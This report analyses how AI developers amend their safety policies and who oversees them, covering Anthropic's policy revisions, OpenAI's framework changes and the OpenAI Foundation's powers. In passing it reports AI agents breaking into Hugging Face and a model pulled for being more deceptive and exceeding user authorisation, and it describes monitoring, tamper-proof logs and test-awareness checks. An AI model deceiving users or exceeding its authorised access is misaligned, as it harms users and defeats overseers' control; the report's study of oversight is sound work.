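How firm a promise in a safety policy is depends on the procedure for removing it. All twelve policies in METR's December 2025 comparison provide for changes. Anthropic and OpenAI both used their procedures to make major changes in 2026. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to stop training under certain conditions, and OpenAI tightened its rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

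### Who proposes, approves and publishes a change

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The officer is an employee who carries out the policy and decides how to interpret it. The Board of Directors approves changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees whose task is to protect the company's mission rather than its investors. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

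The policy gives nobody outside the company a way to propose or delay a change. It sets no notice period, so the public may first read a new rule on the day it takes effect. The trust has a right to be consulted, but the Board can make a change over its objection.

The trust has more power elsewhere in the same document. Anthropic needs its approval to choose outside reviewers for its risk reports. Anthropic also needs approval from both the trust and the Board to go ahead when a major part of its justification is that rivals' models create similar dangers anyway. But both powers exist only in the policy, and the Board could remove them by amendment after consulting the trust. The trust's separate role in choosing directors might stop the Board from doing so.

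Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group recommends amendments to the framework and OpenAI's leadership decides on them, overseen by a board committee. Release decisions follow the same process. OpenAI thanked external researchers and industry peers for their insights on the 2025 revision, so outsiders had some part in it, but only because OpenAI chose to ask them.

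Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which was at version 3.0 when METR made its comparison, also provides for updates. The February 2025 edition assigned an internal committee, the AGI Safety Council, to review periodically how the framework was working. It did not require outside consent for any change.

xAI's policy differs in kind because of one word. It sets out thresholds, metrics and procedures that xAI "may utilize", in the wording METR quotes. A company that has promised only that it may follow a procedure can stop following it without amending anything.

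Readers sometimes get a policy's wording changed. After Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and Anthropic (2026) reworded both in version 3.1 five weeks later. One passage defined a threshold that could have referred to either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic says neither correction significantly changed the policy's substance.

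### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic's changelog is an unusually full record of how one developer has revised its rules.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes | Constraint on Anthropic (a judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy | Starting point |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Less prescriptive tests and safeguards; full testing at least every six months instead of three | Looser on method |
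| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | One security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No more general pause commitment; regular risk reports and public goals | Looser on stopping, tighter on reporting |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold; explicit freedom to pause in other cases | About the same |
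| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Fewer staff see complete risk reports; Anthropic must disclose each redaction | Mixed |

The first four versions covered 29 months, and the next five appeared within four and a half months. Frequent revision is not necessarily a bad sign, because several of these changes corrected defects, and without revision a policy would soon become outdated as models change.

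In 2024, Anthropic loosened two rules in its safety policy after breaking them. Its review of the first year under the policy found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and had not designed some tests to establish the required safety margin. Anthropic reported these lapses itself and judged that they had posed minimal risk. The revised policy extended the deadline to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic explained, plausibly, that short deadlines led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet calculate the margin reliably. But the revision also meant that outsiders could no longer hold Anthropic to the old deadline.

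Anthropic's record of changes to its safety policy is also least detailed for the largest revision. For version 2.2, which changed one footnote, the company published a marked-up copy and a paragraph explaining the change. Its list of versions links to no marked-up copy of version 3.0. The changelog entry calls version 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate post.

Independent tracking does not yet show whether developers loosen their safety rules more often than they tighten them. METR counts promises only as present or absent, so it misses those that become weaker. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker, compares saved copies of web pages and counts the sentences that changed, which cannot show whether a rule became looser or tighter. In August, for example, it logged an update to the page for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, with one of eight sentences modified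 and none added or removed. The change was a new featured article, and the tracker rated it as low severity.

### What version 3.0 removed

Until February 2026, Anthropic presented its safety policy as a condition on its own conduct, regardless of what competitors did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Under the original 2023 text, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outpaced its safety procedures.

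Version 3.0 split this commitment into two columns, and version 3.4 keeps them. The first lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do. The second lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, and the company says it cannot commit to following this column unilaterally.

The gap between what Anthropic promises and what it believes is needed is easiest to see for models that could help a well-resourced team develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the industry make a strong case that such teams could not bypass the safeguards or steal the model. That would probably require security at about "SL4", a level on the research organisation RAND's scale meant to withstand very capable state attackers. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses against simpler weapons, applied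 to more kinds of request.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if its work on AI research contributes to a doubling of the rate of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
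- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is when outsiders would most want somebody to slow down. The first applies only if Anthropic has a lead, and the second only if all its competitors have strong safeguards, so a single careless developer is enough to release Anthropic from it.

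In exchange, the public gets more information. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risks, and acknowledge when a model poses significant risks, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. Of the five powers, outsiders gained some power to know, but they lost a clear rule for judging a decision to continue.

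### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' answers

Anthropic says a collective action problem undermined its old commitment. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, and with no law to restrain its rivals, a promise would restrain only Anthropic. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism, which also reported that the company blamed an anti-regulatory political climate.

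Semafor reported that a board member gave a different reason, preferring flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. An advance commitment is useful because it still holds when the person who made it wants to be released. If Anthropic can drop its commitments whenever the pressure grows, outsiders have to trust its judgement when that judgement is under most strain.

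Critics disputed both the change and the company's account of it. Kaplan denied that it was a U-turn. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, replied that the old commitment was clearly written as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have said so if it had meant to pause only when others accepted equivalent policies. The commenter's reading is better supported, because the new policy's introduction describes the old commitment as applying "without regard to" what other developers did.

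Futurism accepted that the argument about rivals might have some truth, but asked why a company that could not control its competitors should stop leading by example. It also found the timing suspicious, because Anthropic announced the change on the day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the US defence secretary, who threatened to cut the company off unless it relaxed its limits on military use. The timing is weak evidence that the two were linked, because the dispute concerned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which fall under Anthropic's rules on permitted uses, and dropping the pause commitment would not have settled it.

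*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, cautiously sided with the company. GovAI thought it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow in practice. It valued the new reports but noted that they still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

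Later events complicate the claim that a developer cannot slow down alone. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and described the decision as independent of any safety incident. Both companies therefore judged that they could pause for several weeks in a close race. The old policy could have required a much longer pause, so these events do not prove that Anthropic was wrong, but they show how much now depends on the company's discretion. Version 3.1 confirmed that Anthropic is free to pause whenever it chooses, but outsiders cannot make it do so.

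### How OpenAI tightened its rules

OpenAI moved in the other direction in August 2026, changing its practice before its framework. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that Astra might have reached the Critical level, and the company began applying its new monitoring whenever the model used software tools. On 18 August it disclosed that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin reported that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. By then OpenAI also required the monitoring during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, for any model at least as capable as Sol.

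OpenAI had not yet updated its published framework. When *Path to Astra* declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, it linked to the April 2025 version. For several weeks, readers had to piece together OpenAI's rules from that version and a series of announcements.

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Airlines and nuclear plants have long used them. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model. Under the guidelines, developers should check whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further work. They should also keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions and have serious alerts pause a run automatically. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north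 star", invited feedback and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

By November the requirements were firmer. Besides holding safety reviews at each stage, OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses that involve tools. But it writes that its decisions "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group, which is vaguer than the 2025 framework, where the group has a standing duty to recommend safeguards. This may be loose wording in a blog post, but if it is deliberate, the review that outsiders hear about most would be optional.

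The stricter standards seem to have had some effect. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, praised OpenAI for cancelling the release and for publicising the decision. Sam Altman, however, described it as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A product that misleads customers is also a commercial problem, so the cancellation is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers liked.

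Outsiders influenced these changes but had no formal role in them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the added urgency, the Hugging Face incident and the early test results for Astra. The test results came from inside the company, but the incident became public because Hugging Face disclosed it. Without that disclosure, OpenAI might have learned the same lesson more slowly or less publicly. Hugging Face did not draft, approve or veto any of the new rules, however, and OpenAI asked for comments on its guidelines only after writing them.

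OpenAI can also loosen these rules by the same route. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company said it had "incurred great cost", and cites experts who put the computing costs of investigating the hack at $4 million to $15 million. That is small for a company with annual revenue of about $40 billion, but OpenAI has to pay for the extra computing used in monitoring for as long as the rule lasts. The pressure to relax the rule will probably grow as memories of the breach fade.

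Staffing changes can matter as much as changes to a policy's text. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team in July and moved senior members to other teams. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said that the research leaders for each area of risk reported to its head of safety. Outsiders have no good way to tell which account is right, and either arrangement would be compatible with the same published framework.

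### When a rival releases a model without safeguards

Some developers' safety policies allow them to change their requirements in response to competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) noted that the clause applies even to models at the Critical level.

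OpenAI starts with a requirement that can be weakened in response to a rival's conduct. Anthropic has no general duty to delay, but takes one on when it is ahead or when its rivals are careful. Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 edition of its framework, warning that whether it adopted the protocols at all might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

A threshold's definition can also contain a competitor clause. Meta considers how far its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a natural reading, a model no longer does so once a rival has released something equally capable, so Meta's obligations could shrink without anyone invoking an exception. OpenAI avoids this in its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons by measuring a model's help against the tools available in 2021, a baseline that a rival's later release cannot change. For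 novel weapons, Anthropic similarly measures its models' help against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

The case for competitor clauses rests on marginal risk, the danger a new model adds beyond that of existing models. If anyone can download a model that explains how to attack a power grid, keeping a similar model behind strict safeguards protects few people and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. A developer with strict safeguards may also lose customers to a less careful rival, and with them the money and influence it could have used to improve safety. Without an explicit clause, a developer could respond to competition by amending its whole policy, as Anthropic did, whereas OpenAI's clause at least obliges it to announce the exception and keep its safeguards somewhat stronger than the rival's.

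Small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first unprotected model creates a 1% yearly chance of disaster and that each similar model adds 0.1 percentage points. A developer could honestly conclude that its own release would not meaningfully increase the risk. If ten developers reasoned that way and released their models, the chance would double to 2%.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival only partly limits the damage. Two developers with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other, since each would have to remain the safer one. But if a third released a model with hardly any safeguards, both could relax their own until they were only slightly more protective. Anthropic warned that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if careful ones paused, but under a competitor clause they could also set the safety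 standard for careful developers that continued.

The clause also requires a judgement that developers are badly placed to make. A company can test a rival's product, but it can't easily see how the rival monitors its models internally, just as Hugging Face could not see that OpenAI's monitors were off. The developer that wants to relax its rules also decides whether the evidence is good enough. Commercial pressure on such judgements is real. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the 2025 update followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The company's head of preparedness, however, credited automation with striking a good balance.

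OpenAI now argues for common standards, which would remove much of the reason for such clauses. On 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before their models cross agreed thresholds. They cited the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's own pause, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text) and other tests. InfoCom reported that Jakub Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published.

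The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what governments would do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. If it works, careful developers will have less to fear from careless competitors. But if developers alone control the body, they could agree to weaken the common standard, and the people who bear the risk would still have no vote.

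## OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI's managers can rewrite their safety policy without any outsider's consent, but they do not ultimately decide who runs the company. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business that builds and sells the models, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the foundation on the public's behalf. The foundation is a guardian body, meaning a trust, foundation or committee that has power over a company to protect its mission rather than its investors.

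### Beneficiaries who cannot sue

A charity has no shareholders. Its directors must use its assets for a stated purpose that benefits the public or some part of it, such as the sick. The people who benefit do not own the assets or elect the directors, and in general they cannot sue if the directors misuse the money. One reason is that if everyone could sue, a large charity might spend much of its income defending lawsuits from people who disagreed with its choices. American states therefore leave enforcement mainly to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer.

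OpenAI was founded in Delaware in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also has authority because the non-profit operates and holds assets there. Both officials answer to voters in their own states, although most of the beneficiaries they represent live elsewhere.

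Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, took it to trial over its charitable mission. In May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Everyone else can write to an attorney general but has no right to an answer.

### The 2023 board crisis

On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do this, and investors had no vote. Most of the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, and investors pressed for Altman's return. He was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust had prompted the dismissal, rather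 than concerns about AI safety.

The review's finding means the crisis was not a case of a board trying and failing to stop a dangerous model. But a board that cannot trust its chief executive is badly placed to judge safety, because most of what it knows about the models comes from him and his staff. Tasha McCauley, a director who voted for the dismissal, testified in Musk's case that the board had little confidence it was properly informed and that she expected the stakes to rise, Courthouse News reported.

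The crisis shows how a legal power can depend on people who have no formal part in it. The directors could have kept Altman out and stayed in control of OpenAI. But if the staff had left, the non-profit would have controlled a company with few people able to do its work, while the same researchers carried on at Microsoft, beyond the non-profit's reach. Employees and investors reversed the board's decision without its willing consent, so they had effective power over the board, although no document gave them any. Weiss calls this kind of influence informal control.

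A board might find a narrower decision easier to defend. Employees who would resign over losing their chief executive might accept a two-month delay to one model, which would harm them far less. The 2023 reversal is therefore stronger evidence about a board's power to replace managers than about its power to hold back a release. The two cases would be more alike if a long delay threatened the company's funding.

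### How outsiders changed the restructuring plan

From 2019 the non-profit ran its business through a subsidiary that it fully controlled. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, and any profit above the caps was to go to the non-profit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into an independent company, leaving the non-profit to do charitable work in fields such as health and education.

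Jennings had already opened a review in October 2024, after the first news of the plan, and she hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help. In April 2025 the coalition Not For Private Gain published a letter urging both attorneys general to stop the restructuring. The letter's signatories included three Nobel laureates, according to Weiss. OpenAI changed its plan in May and agreed to keep the non-profit in control. It still defended its legal position that month, telling Bonta's office that many of the arguments in a petition against the restructuring failed once the facts were stated fairly (OpenAI, 2025).

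Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure, the first plan and the final result. The table below gives the main differences.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Non-profit's control | Full control of management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Approval on safety and security; appoints directors |
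| Attorneys general's oversight | Yes | No, as far as the business was concerned | Over the foundation's powers and the agreed terms |
| Non-profit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No special right |
| Non-profit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | About $130 billion, or 26%, plus a warrant |

The coalition judged the result much better than the first plan but still contrary to the charity's mission. The non-profit lost most of its control over ordinary business decisions, as well as its special claim on AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI, so the non-profit could have kept AGI off the market, but the new terms removed that exclusion.

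The coalition's effect is hard to determine. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and Jennings's review began six months before the coalition's letter. The attorneys general had legal leverage because OpenAI wanted their assurance that they would not object. The coalition had no such leverage, but its letter made it harder for the attorneys general to approve a weak deal quietly. Ordinary people who could be harmed by a developer's decisions thus had a route to influence that they lack when a developer amends its safety policy, although it worked only because two officials chose to act.

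Those officials also had other interests to consider. The first commitment in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is to keep OpenAI's headquarters in California. The memorandum's preamble mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year for the state's economy. A Californian official can properly consider these benefits, but they do little for most of the charity's beneficiaries.

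### The foundation's stake and powers

The restructuring created a new company, OpenAI Group, which the foundation partly owns and controls. The foundation's percentage has probably fallen since, because new investors have received shares. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If the company issued new shares for all of it, the foundation's stake fell to

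26% × (852 − 122) ÷ 852 = 22.3%,

which would be worth about $190 billion, as Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated in a September review of the restructuring. Stokel-Walker still put the stake at 26% in November.

The warrant gives the foundation more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worries that this gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public. The worry is reasonable, though any large shareholding creates some of the same incentive. The foundation's wealth lets it spend more on charity, but also brings its interests closer to those of the investors it is supposed to restrain.

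The foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, rather than from the size of its stake. These shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On the board of nine that OpenAI had in early September 2026, that meant three directors a year. If the foundation's own 26% counts in the vote, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support a removal that it opposed. Shareholders can therefore remove a director they think too cautious, but the foundation alone would choose the replacement.

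The memorandum with California adds these terms:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, amend its governance guidelines or sell material assets.
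- The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for the Class N shares or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

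These terms are firmer than a safety policy because OpenAI cannot amend them alone. The memorandum ends only if both parties agree, and a court in San Francisco settles disputes, so the attorney general can enforce it. The 21-day notice gives him time to study a proposal, with experts the foundation pays for, but it does not give him a veto. If OpenAI went ahead over his objection, he would have to persuade a judge to stop it.

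The public gets little information beyond a yearly report. In its September review, the coalition checked 20 commitments from the agreements. It rated OpenAI as compliant on five and presumed compliance on another eight because no public information confirmed or contradicted it. It suspected breaches of three, including the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The coalition is a critic of the restructuring, but the eight presumptions fairly reflect how little outsiders can check.

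### How a release decision reaches the foundation

Astra, the model that OpenAI slowed in August 2026, is an example of how the company decides on a release. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand further safeguards or block the release. A release therefore needs the agreement of both the chief executive and the committee.

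OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Public accounts attribute the decision to the company, but they do not reveal what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or whether the foundation's committee asked for the delay, approved it afterwards or had no part in it. When OpenAI later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) also attributed the decision to the company.

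There is some public evidence that the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in Musk's case in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays, and that its requests for information had held up a model on many other occasions. He said that nobody had pushed back. Kolter had earlier declined to tell O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

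This testimony shows that a body outside OpenAI's management affected when models came out. It leaves open which models were involved, how long they were delayed and what worried the committee. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. A refusal that blocked a major launch would be a better test, but none is publicly known. The public learned of the two delays through a lawsuit, because no rule requires the committee to announce them.

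It is unclear how far the committee's power extends beyond releases. Under the memorandum, the committee is to have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Read broadly, that right could let the committee stop OpenAI from weakening the Preparedness Framework or restarting a suspicious test, but it could also be read to cover little more than releases. Its scope depends on a contract between the foundation and the company, and on a September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. OpenAI has published neither, so outsiders cannot tell who holds the residual control rights over safety.

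The distinction mattered in July 2026, because a power over releases alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which resulted from decisions about an internal test. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. After the breach, OpenAI gave the committee oversight of the investigation.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, so they may lack the time and staff to use even broad authority. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a grant-making organisation. He was answering a question about safety research, so he may have meant only that the company does the research. Either way, a committee without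 its own experts must rely on the company's tests and explanations, and similar reliance left the 2023 board feeling uninformed.

### What a public benefit corporation must balance

OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The board decides how to weigh them (Claims Journal, 2026).

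The duty is easy to satisfy. A director meets it by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve that decision. In the earlier example, a delay costs the company $200 million and spares the public $500 million in expected harm. A board could choose the delay because the public benefit is larger, or reject it because the cost is certain and the risk disputed. A court would probably accept either decision.

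Very few people can take the board to court over the balance. Delaware allows such a suit only from shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At a valuation of $852 billion, 2% is about $17 billion, so a listing would lower the threshold to $2 million. A safety group could then raise the money to buy enough shares, but it would still have to show that no sensible person would choose the board's balance. Users, neighbours and victims cannot bring this kind of claim, though they can sue over other legal wrongs.

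The legal form therefore allows directors to be cautious more than it requires them to be. Weiss argues that it adds little even to that freedom, because directors of an ordinary Delaware company can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly connect it to long-term value, and courts rarely second-guess them.

OpenAI's rule for safety decisions is stricter than the ordinary balance because directors must disregard shareholders' returns. The rule's effect depends on what the mission means. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's mission statement no longer contains the word "safely". When OpenAI announced the restructuring, it said that the new wording served the same goal, but Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies non-profit accountability, warned that the change would make it hard to hold the boards responsible for safety.

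Ebrahim's concern has some force. A director who wants an early release could argue that the model will speed up medical research, or that its revenue will pay for safety work, and both arguments appeal to humanity's benefit rather than shareholders' returns. The attorneys general have taken a firmer view of the mission. They told OpenAI's board, in a joint letter published by MLex, that its charitable mission required it to ensure AI's safe deployment and that they would enforce this. The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will follow, which include long-term safety. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. But the company's certificate of incorporation omits that promise, so the coalition doubts that the promise is legally binding.

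If the company neglected the mission, the foundation could replace the company's directors or, as a large shareholder, sue. If the foundation failed to act, the attorneys general could take the foundation's directors to court for breach of their duties. People harmed by the company's decisions therefore depend on the foundation or the attorneys general to intervene, and both may have reasons not to.

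### Overlapping boards

This arrangement depends largely on the foundation's directors being willing to oppose the company. In early September 2026 the foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. A director who votes to halt a release in one role must therefore consider the company's finances in the other. By the coalition's count, six of the ten also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. They included David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July and run companies that are OpenAI customers.

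Critics doubt that people in this position can exercise independent control. When the restructuring was approved, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because the non-profit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about two delays slightly weakens that claim. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the terms were stronger than earlier proposals but that directors on both boards would find it hard not to be dazzled by possible profits. By contrast, Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the safety committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the agreement.

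The agreements contain several safeguards against divided loyalty. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, which may help an honest director notice a conflict but gives nobody a reason to resist pressure. Kolter's position offers more protection because he serves only on the foundation's board, yet may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees and receives the information the company's directors regularly get. This partly answers McCauley's complaint about the 2023 board, if managers tell the company's directors what they need to know.

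The attorneys general also required the foundation to have, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who served only on its board. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and has worked on model evaluations for the US government. He joined the safety committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Because he also advises the government's AI standards centre, he will recuse himself from its model evaluations and from any of its work concerning OpenAI.

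Christiano is a stronger choice than the deadline required. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he has warned that AI could soon cause an irreversible loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also has the technical knowledge to question the company's evidence, which addresses Weiss's worry about guardians who mean well but lack competence.

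Christiano's appointment does not give independent directors a majority on the safety committee. O'Brien reported in November 2025 that the committee had four members, three of whom also sat on the company's board. If those three have stayed, Kolter and Christiano have two votes out of five. They can ask awkward questions, and either's resignation would embarrass OpenAI, but they need the vote of a colleague from the company's board to halt a release.

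The foundation controls the company only while it holds its Class N shares, and the memorandum lets the foundation's board decide whether to give them up. If nobody else has joined or left, nine of the board's eleven directors also serve the company. The directors would have to justify giving up the shares as good for the mission, and the attorney general could challenge them in court. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, and the coalition has asked it to confirm that the foundation will keep its powers after the listing.

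## Anthropic's trust, founder share and employee share

Anthropic's guardian body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses a majority of the company's directors. As Anthropic prepared to list its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, it created a special share for its founders and a separate class of shares for its employees. The founders can now win any general shareholder vote, and with the employees' support they can apparently overrule the trust.

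### How the trust works

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written by the lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic (Morley, Berger and Simmerman), describes it as a "purpose trust" under Delaware law. A purpose trust serves an aim, whereas most trusts hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The trustees of Anthropic's trust must ensure that the company balances its profits against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its mission, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

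The trust has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board picked the first five after a year-long search. The trustees now choose new members, but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms so that they regularly reconsider each other's membership. The first group included Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. Later members include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who Anthropic says has worked across law, government, academia and technology, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

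The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. It started with one seat out of five and was to reach a majority within four years of the 2023 announcement. It now elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates the majority to 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic therefore met its deadline, but the trustees could have chosen a majority about 17 months earlier if the phase-in ended in November 2024, as reported by Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses a language model to check its entries.

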